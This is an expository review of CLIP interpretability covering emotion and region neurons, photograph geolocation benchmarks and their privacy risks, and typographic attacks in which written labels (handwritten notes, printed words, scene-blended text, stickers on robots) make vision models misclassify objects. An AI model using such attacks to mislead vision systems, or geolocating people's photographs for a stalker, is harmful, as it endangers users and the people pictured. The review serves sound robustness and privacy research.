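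The image encoder also carries information about valence and arousal. For *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) collected about 120 ratings for each of 1,544 photographs of rooms, shrines, offices and other places. They excluded pictures with people or text, so the ratings could not be predicted from faces or written words. A linear probe on CLIP's image encoder explained 86.5% of the variance in valence and 80.7% in arousal on photographs not used to train it. With a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the figures were 77.6% and 74.5%.

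When Yonekura and colleagues estimated a photograph's ratings from the five photographs most similar to it, CLIP did better than the other transformer on valence but about the same on arousal. This may be because captions mention whether a place is lovely or run-down more often than whether it is exciting. But the two encoders were also trained on different images, so captions may not explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't identify single neurons, and its ratings concern how a place makes viewers feel.

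The evidence from interventions on photographs of faces comes from larger models that generate text. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three of these models. They computed a vector for each of six emotions from the average activations for stories or pictures of those emotions. Adding one of these vectors while Qwen3-VL processed a face raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other five by 1.43 on average. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

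Vectors from stories worked about as well as vectors from pictures, although the two kinds pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. The angle between two vectors is therefore not a reliable guide to whether they share a function. But Xing and colleagues worked with directions inside the language model, so we can't infer from their results whether CLIP's grumpy neuron has a similar effect.

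They also found that the source of the stories or pictures affected the arrangement of the emotions more than the choice of model did. Disgust was closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, in one collection of faces than in another. Valence was fairly stable across sources, while arousal varied more. An atlas made from a single list of words could similarly depend on which words were chosen.

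### Facial expressions and feelings

A happiness neuron that fires for a smile has detected the smile, but the person may not be happy. Goh and colleagues make this point, citing *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). The paper reviews the evidence on the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a recognisable facial expression.

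The review includes a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes, and the correlation between its intensity and measures of the emotion was 0.32. People smile when happy more often than chance, but not reliably enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face. Most studies also didn't report how often an expression appeared without the emotion, which is needed to assess false alarms.

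In two field studies of judo, only 8 of 55 winning fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second produced the kind of smile that people often take as a sign of genuine happiness. All eight in the first study did so during a social interaction. A happiness neuron would probably not respond to many of the other winners, even if they were happy. Western observers associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as anger or a threat.

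In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

Faces still carry information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A system could therefore learn more from faces than the six stereotypes, but CLIP learned from captions, which record what someone wrote about a picture rather than what its subject felt. Barrett and colleagues also found that people's expressions match the stereotypes more closely when they pose an emotion than when they feel one. If many photographs on the web are posed,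 CLIP's emotion neurons may look more reliable on web images than they would on candid photographs.

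## Region neurons and tests of image geolocation

Where a photograph was taken can change its caption as much as a facial expression can. Goh and colleagues note that people are more likely to discuss blizzards in Canada and Vegemite in Australia. In every CLIP model they examined, they found region neurons, each of which responds to one part of the world.

A region neuron responds to the names of countries and cities, and to local buildings, clothing, wildlife, well-known public figures and the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. If the region doesn't use the Latin alphabet, the neuron also responds to its script. OpenAI filtered CLIP's training data to English, and Goh and colleagues found no case where the model understood a word in a non-Latin script. Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing still activates the matching region neurons, so a Japanese shop sign can help CLIP work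 out where the shop is.

Many region neurons also fire for their region on a world map, even if the map has no labels. The response is strongest around distinctive coastlines, such as the Gulf of Carpentaria for Australia and the Gulf of Guinea for Africa. Neurons for smaller places, such as New York, may not respond to a world map.

Neurons that aren't region neurons can also respond to maps. An entrepreneurship neuron fires weakly for California, a cold neuron for the Arctic, and an immigration neuron for Latin America. An angel neuron responds to California and to the words "Los Angeles", perhaps more because of spelling than geography. Goh and colleagues recommend checking that a neuron responds to the same region on several maps and to place names from that region.

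### Nested regions and how many neurons they take up

The regions vary greatly in size. A Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to bears, moose, coniferous forest and the top third of a world map, while another neuron covers only the West Coast of the United States.

The neuron for a larger region often doesn't fire when a picture clearly belongs to a smaller region within it. A picture of Los Angeles, for example, may activate the West Coast neuron but not the United States neuron, so an inactive United States neuron is poor evidence that a photograph comes from somewhere else. The United States neuron also generally doesn't fire for the names of American cities, which instead activate narrower neurons such as the West Coast one. The Europe neuron, however, does fire for the names of European cities.

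The set of regions differs between models. All the models have an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom and seem to include it in a Europe neuron. Goh and colleagues suggest that a region is less likely to have its own neuron when it fits into a natural larger group. Australia, which is both a country and a continent, has no obvious larger group. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing results from a handful of models.

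To count region neurons, Goh and colleagues rendered English words as images and found the five that most activated each neuron. They compared these with a list of place names, nationalities and currencies. In RN50x4, all five words were geographic for 64 of the 2,560 neurons, or 2.5%. The share in other models was between 2% and 4%.

This count misses neurons whose top words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. The researchers therefore grouped the neurons by how many of their five words were on the list and estimated what fraction of each group was regional. The total was about 4% of all neurons, or roughly 100, under a fairly conservative definition, and could be as high as 8% under a more liberal one. The difference depends mostly on whether to count neurons with a secondary link to a region, like the entrepreneurship neuron.

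### Three neurons for Africa

RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues had feared that a model trained on English would have fewer, but RN50x4 still represents Africa in much less detail than it does many Western countries. They estimate that about 4% of the region neurons are for Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. CLIP may also represent individual African countries with combinations of neurons, which this count doesn't include.

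An early feature visualization of the South African neuron contained the text "Imbewu", which the researchers learned was the name of a South African television drama.

They labelled more than 400 images to make a conditional-probability plot for another of the three neurons. The strongest activations were for flags, country names, maps, web domains, and the names of television networks and mobile phone companies. Medium activations, which are much more common, mostly related to ethnicity. It was the first neuron they had studied closely in which strong and medium activations differed so clearly.

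They suggest that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but present in every picture of a person, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 images come from Africa. African flags appear in 2% of the images from Africa and 0.01% of the others, and people of African descent appear in 50% of the images from Africa and 5% of the others. About 30 images then contain a flag, and two-thirds of those come from Africa. About 5,450 show people of African descent, but only 9% come from Africa. If a neuron's activation followed the strength of the evidence, it would respond strongly to the few flags and moderately to the many people. A program that treated a moderate activation as proof of location would wrongly place many images of Black Europeans and Americans in Africa.

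The neuron's activation is negative for people of non-African descent and for symbols of other countries, such as the British flag. Many of the lowest values are for pictures of military vehicles and handguns. Goh and colleagues point out that Ghana, whose name activates the neuron most, has a better Global Peace Index rating than most African countries, and wonder whether CLIP learned to dissociate Ghana from weapons. They didn't test this, and it seems far-fetched to me because the neuron also responds to much of the rest of the continent.

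The researchers call this unit the "East Africa" neuron, but Ghana is in West Africa. The label may be a slip, or the neuron may cover a wider area than its name implies. A plot with categories such as flags and ethnicity can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't separate East Africa from West Africa. They admitted that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between the three neurons.

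### How well CLIP locates photographs

Most tests of geolocation measure how many photographs a system places within a given distance of the true location. The usual thresholds are 1 km (roughly the right street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent).

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on IM2GPS, a set of 237 photographs. For each one, they found the photograph with the most similar embedding among a million reference photographs and used that photograph's coordinates as the guess. This placed 32.9% of the photographs within 25 km and 62.0% within 750 km. PlaNet, a geolocation network Google built in 2016, reached 24.5% and 53.6%, and the best system in their comparison reached 43.0% and 66.7%.

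Radford and colleagues used Country211, their test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken, to compare two small CLIP models. One was trained on Flickr photographs and the other on an equally large part of CLIP's usual data. A linear probe on the image encoder found the right country for 23.1% of photographs with the Flickr model and 17.3% with the other. Zero-shot classification reached only about 5% with either. Both image encoders therefore contained much more information about countries than zero-shot classification could use.

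*Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization* (Haas, Alberti and Skreta, 2023) describes StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further to improve the link between pictures and place names. The extra training used 1.1 million Google Street View images with captions that gave the town, region and country. StreetCLIP compares an image with captions to predict the country, then predicts one of that country's 30 most populous cities. On IM2GPS3K, a set of 2,997 Flickr photographs, it beat the original CLIP by only 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, so CLIP had most of this ability before the extra training.

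#### Matching photographs to coordinates

*GeoCLIP* (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) locates photographs without using place names. It keeps CLIP's image encoder frozen, adds two small trainable layers, and trains a location encoder that turns coordinates into an embedding. The training resembles CLIP's, but matches 4.72 million Flickr photographs to coordinates instead of captions. To locate a new photograph, GeoCLIP compares its embedding with those of 100,000 candidate locations and picks the most similar.

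A simple network that receives only latitude and longitude has trouble telling neighbouring streets apart. GeoCLIP therefore first converts the coordinates to

γ(G) = [cos(2πRG), sin(2πRG)]

where G is the position on a flat map and R is a fixed matrix of random numbers. Large numbers in R produce short waves, which give nearby points different values. Small numbers produce long waves, which are better for telling continents apart. GeoCLIP combines three versions of this, from coarse to fine.

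Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues tested two versions of their system with the same frozen CLIP encoder. The version that used a simple network to handle coordinates placed 0.13% of the IM2GPS3K photographs within 1 km, while the full version placed 14.1%. A poor street-level score can therefore come from the way a system handles coordinates, even if CLIP's features contain the necessary information. Accuracy within 750 km fell only from 69.7% to 67.6% when they used 5% of the training photographs, which suggests that the frozen features already contain a good deal of geographic information.

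#### PIGEON and the game of GeoGuessr

Players of the online game GeoGuessr see a Street View scene and guess where it is. For *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP further on 400,000 images from 100,000 of the game's locations. The captions gave the place, the climate, the month, the compass direction and the side of the road on which people drive.

The program divides the world into cells and learns to choose the right one. To make a near miss cost less than a guess on another continent, the researchers gave each cell i the target value

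y_i = exp(−(d_i − d_true) / 75)

where d_i is the distance in kilometres from the photograph to the centre of cell i, and d_true is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. The correct cell gets 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away gets 0.37, and one that is 750 km farther away gets almost nothing.

On 5,000 new Street View locations, PIGEON chose the right country 92.0% of the time, with a median error of 44 km. It outperformed players in GeoGuessr's top 0.01% over 458 matches and won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals. Much of this accuracy comes from using four views of each location instead of one, which raised country accuracy from 74.7% to 87.6% in a simpler version of the system. The full system placed only 5.4% of locations within 1 km of their true position.

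PIGEOTTO, a version for single photographs, was trained on about 4.5 million images from Flickr and Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of IM2GPS3K photographs that each system placed within each distance of the true location. Zero-shot CLIP and StreetCLIP have no figure for 1 km because they only predict city centres.

| System | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
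| Zero-shot CLIP | – | 19.5 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 78.1 |
| StreetCLIP | – | 22.4 | 37.4 | 61.3 | 80.4 |
| GeoCLIP | 14.1 | 34.5 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 83.8 |
| PIGEOTTO | 11.3 | 36.7 | 53.8 | 72.4 | 85.3 |

#### Unfamiliar places

Some of these scores may reflect memorization of particular places. GeoCLIP and PIGEOTTO trained on the same Flickr collection, and Haas and colleagues checked how many test locations were within 100 metres of a photograph in it. The share was between 58% and 77% in four common benchmarks, including IM2GPS3K, but only 8% in GWS15K, a set of Street View images from around the world.

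GeoCLIP placed 3.1% of the GWS15K images within 25 km and 45.7% within 750 km. PIGEOTTO did better, with 9.2% and 65.7%, though on a reconstruction of the dataset because the original wasn't public. Unfamiliar locations probably explain only part of the drop. People upload photographs of landmarks to Flickr, while a random stretch of road may have nothing distinctive in it.

The averages are also a poor measure of accuracy in particular regions. If 5% of a benchmark's photographs came from Africa, a system could get every one of them wrong and still score 95%. CLIP's text encoder has no separate tokens for many of the world's cities, because their names are rare in ordinary text, and Haas, Alberti and Skreta think this makes StreetCLIP less accurate at city level. The problem is presumably worst for places that people seldom write about in English. Scores for each country, along with the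 number of test images from it, would be much more informative than a world average.

### Geolocation in 2026 and its consequences for privacy

Geolocation research still uses CLIP. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) trains a model to generate location embeddings from a photograph and tests it with location encoders including GeoCLIP's. But general-purpose models that accept images can now locate photographs too. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) compares several of them on a test set called PAVED. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 57.5% of the images within 25 km, and GPT-5.5 placed 39.4%. Gemini 3.0 Flash placed 54.7% on its own and 60.0% as part of GeoPAVE, an agent system the study introduces.

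Web search also helps. *GeoSearch* (2026) combines a multimodal language model with reverse image search. With Gemini as the language model, it placed 23.6% of the IM2GPS3K photographs within 1 km and 55.1% within 25 km, well above the systems in the table. Because a search engine might find the test photograph and its location, the study also reports separate results for data leakage.

These tools have legitimate uses. *X Marks the Spot* mentions forensic work, human trafficking cases and verifying news images. A stalker could also use them on a photograph someone has posted online. Many pictures are too ambiguous for this, since a forest or a suburban street could be in many places. But a stalker may already know roughly where the person lives. When Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues restricted GeoCLIP's candidate locations to those within 25 km of the true one, its accuracy within 1 km rose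 from 14.1% to 26.2%.

The PIGEON team published their code but withheld the model's weights because of the risk of misuse. An overlapping team had already made StreetCLIP's weights public. Withholding one model's weights also prevents less misuse as other models catch up. *GeoMetric* (2026) uses an open language model with 8 billion parameters and came first in 15 of 20 comparisons across four benchmarks.

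Other researchers are trying to protect people who post pictures. *GeoCloak* (2026) proposes editing images to defend against geolocation by multimodal language models, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model for the same purpose. Such edits have to remove more than street signs, because region neurons respond to buildings, clothing and wildlife.

### The missing San Francisco neuron

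CLIP often recognised San Francisco, and in OpenAI staff's own photographs it sometimes even recognised a neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. The staff found no San Francisco neuron, however, and could not explain the recognition as a simple combination of concepts such as "California" and "city". They guessed that CLIP encodes the city as a direction in its activations, or in some more complicated way.

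A direction is a weighted sum of neurons. Suppose the San Francisco direction gave equal weight to 100 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4. Its cosine similarity with each of those neurons would be only 1/√100, or 0.1. The images that most activated any one of them could nearly all come from other places, so someone inspecting the neurons one at a time could miss the city. A linear probe could still recognise it by adding up the activations of all 100 neurons.

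*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that linear probes can read location from the activations of models like CLIP. It used these probes to predict where landmarks are from the activations of three MetaCLIP models, which, like CLIP, are trained on images and captions. The probes explained between 53% and 73% of the variance, with higher values for larger models. They explained 39% for Web-SSL DINO, which was trained on the same data without captions. More flexible, non-linear probes did little better on any model, so the image-only model wasn't just storing the same information non-linearly.

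The captions may not account for the whole gap, because the image-only model also had a much shorter training run. And the test used landmarks, so a probe may mostly be recognising famous buildings. The results make OpenAI's guess more plausible, but they don't identify a San Francisco direction.

A transformer-based CLIP also sometimes mixes location with other subjects. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) finds the text descriptions that best match the output of each attention head. For one head in layer 20 of ViT-L, these describe a photograph taken in Beijing, retro colour filters and urban street fashion, among other things. None of these studies tests whether switching off region neurons makes geolocation worse, so it is unclear how much CLIP relies on those neurons for geolocation.

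OpenAI doesn't count correct and incorrect guesses in its anecdote about neighbourhoods, so this evidence is also weaker than it sounds. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test with 9,085 Street View images from eight areas of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Koreatown and Venice Beach. Zero-shot CLIP chose the right area 39.0% of the time. A linear classifier on the frozen image features did no better, at 38.5%. Training the image encoder as well raised accuracy to between 75.9% and 82.1%.

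About 80% of the test images were within 50 metres of a training location, so the adapted encoders may have memorised particular streets. The classifier on frozen features had the same advantage but didn't improve on zero-shot CLIP. This suggests that CLIP's knowledge of a city doesn't reliably extend to its neighbourhoods, although Lee and colleagues caution that a stronger probe might find more in the frozen features. Retraining the whole encoder helped unevenly, raising accuracy by 60.6 percentage points in Hollywood but only 6.7 in Venice Beach.

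They also erased parts of the test images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. For one of the adapted encoders, removing vegetation changed 7.9% of the predictions, removing the sky changed 5.7%, and removing text changed 1.8%. These figures suggest that blurring the street signs in a photograph would often fail to hide where it was taken. They don't show which cue matters most per pixel, because vegetation and sky usually cover more of a street scene than signs do.

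## Attack experiments: written labels that override what is pictured

Neuron 1330 in RN50x4, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$". When OpenAI's researchers printed dollar signs over a picture of a dog, the model classified it as a piggy bank, as might be expected if CLIP uses that neuron to recognise piggy banks. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack, in which text is added to a scene so that a model classifies it by the words instead of the objects.

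A typographic attack on an image classifier needs only pen and paper. Goh and colleagues put wrong labels on several everyday objects, and the labels often changed the classification. In their best-known example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten label that read "iPod". Most earlier attacks needed a computer to make tiny changes to many pixels, or to design a sticker that made a network classify whatever it was stuck to as a toaster.

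### The automated test of 2021

To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues wrote a program that printed a text on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, always in the same font and at the same eight places. A linear probe on RN50x4 then classified the images. An attack succeeded if the top prediction changed to the target class. Before the attacks, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

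| Target class | Printed text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a 97% success rate. In one example, the model's top prediction for a photograph of a chihuahua was "chihuahua", at 17.5%. When the word "pizza" was printed on the photograph eight times, the model gave pizza a probability of 83.7% and chihuahua 1.5%.

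The four texts cover similar shares of the image, so the large differences in success must come mostly from the words and the target classes. The researchers selected the texts for their effect. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text, and found others, including "shark" and "pizza", by searching the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well. The success rates therefore show how well a chosen text can work, and a word picked at random would probably do worse.

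### The Stroop comparison

Goh and colleagues compared these errors with the Stroop effect. Psychologists usually demonstrate it with colour words in the wrong ink, such as the word "green" printed in red. People asked to name the ink colour are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink match. When the researchers used zero-shot classification to sort such images by colour, CLIP had a very high error rate. CLIP performs the same calculation for every image, so it can't slow down on difficult ones as people do.

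The comparison with a Stroop experiment is loose, because CLIP receives only one caption per colour and no instruction to ignore the word, as a person would. "Green" is a reasonable caption for an image of the word "green", whatever the ink. Zero-shot tests with handwritten labels have the same problem, because someone who captioned a photograph of an apple labelled "iPod" would probably mention the iPod. The ImageNet test is less open to this objection, since its linear probe was trained on labelled photographs to name the object.

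### Early replications

Other researchers could repeat the attacks immediately because OpenAI had published the weights of some CLIP models. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) tried many variations and compared CLIP with ResNeXt, a classifier trained without captions. They described CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later". For example, CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee with more than 98% confidence.

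The examples also include labels that failed. On a picture of a Model T car, a small "bike" lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" changed it. "Meat loaf" written on an empty crossword puzzle changed the classification, but it had to be much larger when other words filled the background. On a picture of a French loaf, black letters changed the classification but red ones didn't. CLIP still classified a picture of a garden spider correctly, with 81% confidence, when the title "Charlotte's Web" was written on it.

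Noever and Noever tested only one or a few images of each kind, so their results don't give success rates. Some comparisons also changed more than one thing, such as the labels on the car, which differed in wording as well as size. But the examples show that "read first, look later" is too strong as a general rule.

### Photographs with handwritten notes

Later researchers built larger collections of photographs with physical labels. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) lists three earlier ones: PAINT with 110 images, a set by Materzyńska and colleagues with 180, and RTA-100 with 1,000. The SCAM collection has 1,162 photographs, with 660 objects and 206 attack words. Nine people took the pictures with different phones, each time placing a sticky note with an unrelated English word next to an object.

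Each photograph has two edited versions. One covers the word with a patch in the colour of the note, and the other replaces it with the same word in a computer font. The scene stays the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the writing.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, such as "clock" and "taxi". They also posed this choice as a question to larger vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer in text. Some results are below, as percentages of correct answers.

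| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 (LAION-2B) | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG-14 (LAION-2B) | 99.4 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
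| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Handwritten words lowered the accuracy of the 99 CLIP-type models by 26 percentage points on average. Each model chose between the pictured object and the written word. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but OpenAI's own CLIP models scored well under 40% in the table because they chose the written word much more often. However, the test always offers the written word as an answer. A note reading "taxi" might do little harm to a program that sorts photographs only into clocks, lamps and chairs.

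Westerhoff and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that printed words are a good substitute for handwriting in research. Among CLIP-type models with over 90% accuracy on the covered notes, handwriting succeeded on an average of 359 photographs and print on 495. Print was stronger but affected largely the same pictures, including 341 (95%) of the 359. For the vision-language models, the totals were closer, at 325 for handwriting and 297 for print, but print worked on only 201 of the 325 photographs where handwriting did. Printed words can therefore be used to estimate a vision-language model's overall vulnerability to handwriting, but not to predict reliably which photographs it will get wrong.

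#### Text that blends into the scene

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to insert misleading class names in seven visual styles. The wording and placement suit the scene, whereas sticky notes look out of place in many photographs. The edits noticeably changed a median of 11.5% of each image. The researchers used these pictures to test five transformer-based CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-caption pairs. Between 54.6% and 62.3% of the answers named the object, and between 31.0% and 36.9% named the inserted word.

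The five models averaged 57.7% correct on the images with inserted words. Liu and colleagues report in *Label-Free Localization* that the same models average 81.5% on ordinary pictures of the same 100 classes. The models chose the inserted word for 34% of the images on average, more than the 24-point drop in accuracy, so some of those images must have been ones the models would have got wrong anyway.

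Small test sets make such figures less certain. In their two papers, Liu and colleagues tested the same five models on the 180 photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. One paper reports an average accuracy of 45.6%, and the results in the other average 51.3%. The gap is about ten photographs, which a small difference in procedure could explain.

### Training data, architecture and size

OpenAI's original CLIP models, whatever their size, are much more vulnerable than most later ones. Across all the CLIP-type models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable link between the number of parameters and accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture.

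One transformer design, ViT-B-16, scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the handwritten notes, depending on its training data. A model trained on an unfiltered selection from CommonPool, a large pool of web images with captions, scored 88.7%. The score was only 71.2% when an OpenAI CLIP model had selected the CommonPool pairs whose image and caption matched best. This kind of filter may favour images with writing in them, because a picture of a caption's words would match that caption well.

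A model that can't read the note can't be misled by it, so high accuracy under attack doesn't always mean that a model handles text well. The model trained on the larger version of the DataComp collection scored 68.4%, and the one trained on the smaller version scored 80.1%, possibly because the larger collection made the model better at reading text. Testing each encoder's reading ability separately would help to decide this.

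The effects of architecture are smaller. On average, OpenAI's transformers got 43.6% right and its ResNets 35.8%. SigLIP models scored 75.8%, compared with 69.0% for CLIP models trained on the same data. Westerhoff and colleagues report that transformers with smaller patches are generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small patches preserve the shapes of letters better. When trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B scored 74.7% with 32×32-pixel patches and 69.2% with 16×16-pixel patches. The evidence beyond this pair is less clear, since ViT-bigG has even smaller patches but scored 70.9%.

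### Vision-language models built on image encoders

All the LLaVA models in the test use ViT-L-14-336, the OpenAI encoder that got 33.9% right on its own. The 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaVA reached about 58%, and the 34 billion version reached 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore still contain much information about the object, even when it matches the caption for the written word better than the one for the object. The language model can use that information, partly because such systems usually receive a vector for each image patch, while CLIP compares a single vector with the captions.

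Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the smaller models' weakness to their image encoders and the larger models' strength to their language models. But when they replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better in their test, keeping the language model and training the same, robustness didn't clearly improve and overall performance fell. Larger models don't always do better, either. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, got 71.0% right, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

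Another benchmark, RIO-Bench, also gives mixed results on model size. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) took photographs that already contained text and asked models which of four objects was present. They then added the name of one of the wrong options, away from the existing text. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 93.5% to 73.7% in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 92.5% to 68.3% in the 13-billion-parameter version, so here the larger model lost more. Words closer in meaning to the right answer lowered accuracy slightly more. The smaller model scored 75.9% with the most distant words and 71.5% with the closest.

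Liu and colleagues tested newer open models on the attacked questions from RIO-Bench. Qwen3-VL scored 63.0% with 4 billion parameters, 70.1% with 8 billion and 65.0% with 30 billion, although the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion at a time. InternVL3.5 scored 58.2% with 8 billion and 53.1% with 14 billion, and Gemma 3 scored 44.4% with 4 billion and 48.2% with 12 billion. These results suggest that moderately larger models aren't reliably better under attack, but they don't show how much accuracy each model lost to the added words.

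RIO-Bench also has questions that a model can only answer by reading, such as what a sign says. These are useful because ignoring text improves a model's score on a benchmark that only asks about objects. A self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian with "STOP" printed on their shirt and also obey a real stop sign. On the reading questions, misleading phrases placed elsewhere in the picture lowered the smaller LLaVA's accuracy from 49.5% to 45.1%.

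GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did best in these tests, losing under 3 points and about 8 points respectively on the handwritten notes. Both models have since been superseded, and a sticky note with an unrelated word is a fairly simple attack. SceneTAP uses a language model to plan misleading text that looks natural in its surroundings. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that SceneTAP misled state-of-the-art vision-language models even in physical scenes. The same study uses physical stickers to test household robots that rely on CLIP. A wrong label could make such a robot pick up the wrong object.

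### Whether the text acts through multimodal neurons

The experiments leave little doubt that text in a picture can change a model's output. Goh and colleagues also write that typographic attacks only work on models with multimodal neurons. OpenAI describes the dog with the dollar signs as "forcing the finance neuron to fire". But the researchers changed the picture by adding "$$$", which presumably affected many other neurons too.

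The linear probe learned its weights from ImageNet photographs, few of which can have shown a Siamese cat next to the word "meow". For the word to raise the probe's score for Siamese cats, it must therefore activate some of the same features that pictures of cats do. This is good evidence that written words and objects share part of CLIP's representation.

But the shared part could be many neurons rather than one. A linear probe can add up small contributions from many neurons, as in the San Francisco example, so the success rate can't show whether one neuron or a hundred produced the effect.

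The neuron that led the researchers to the "trash" attack responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces. The attack produced "waste container" 95.4% of the time, although the score for necklaces might also have risen if the word acted through this neuron alone. Either the probe gives the neuron much less weight for necklaces, or the word also activates other neurons that separate the two classes.

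A direct test would be to set neuron 1330 to zero while CLIP processes images with "$$$" on them, and count how many attacks still succeed. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on attention heads in transformer-based CLIPs. Linear probes showed that information about the printed word rises sharply in the second half of the network, after a few heads that attend strongly to text. When the researchers shifted those heads' attention away from the image patches, the attacks became less effective. These heads therefore help printed text influence the model in transformers, but the result doesn't show whether the information they pass on later reaches units that also respond to the pictured object.

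It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on a word's meaning. Noever and Noever found that an apple labelled "beetle" was classified as a bee, and took this as a match between related concepts, but "beetle" also begins with "bee". Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, consider the mechanism of typographic attacks unresolved, and built a dataset to separate the effects of meaning and appearance. It pairs synonyms that look different, and words that look alike but differ in meaning. If meaning drives an attack, a synonym of the attack word should work about as well as the word itself, and a lookalike should not.

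## Training-data studies: why CLIP learns to read text in images

Typographic attacks work only if a model can read at least a little, yet CLIP was trained solely to match images with captions. Researchers have tested how well CLIP reads and then searched its training data for the cause of this ability.

### What CLIP can read

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested the image encoder of ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's transformer-based models, without the text encoder. They rendered each class name as text on a white background and assigned each photograph to the class whose image of its name had the embedding most similar to the photograph's. For example, a photograph of a playground should be closest to the image of the word "playground".

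Matching photographs to pictures of the class names gave the right class for 15.58% of the photographs in Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, and 10.58% of those in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Random guesses would be right 0.27% of the time on Places365 and 0.1% on ImageNet (the published table swaps these two figures). The same model did much better with typed class names, reaching 37.25% on Places365 and 56.72% on ImageNet. Still, the image encoder places many photographs near the picture of the right name, even though CLIP's training compares images only with captions, never with other images.

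In another test, Materzyńska and colleagues rendered 20,000 real words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters as images. Given an image, CLIP picked the matching typed string from 20,000 candidates for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the nonsense strings. Given a typed string, it picked the matching image for 91.46% of the real words and 79.19% of the nonsense strings.

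A string such as "vfnpcd" has no meaning, and CLIP had almost certainly never encountered it. If the model recognised words only as familiar shapes or by what they refer to, it could not have matched such a string. Both encoders must therefore record something about the letters separately from meaning.

The lower score for nonsense is harder to interpret. Real words may be easier because they have meaning, but familiar letter sequences may also help. Short nonsense strings are also easy to confuse. If each length was equally common, about 3,300 of the strings would have had three letters. Only 17,576 three-letter strings exist, so many of those used would have differed from another by a single letter.

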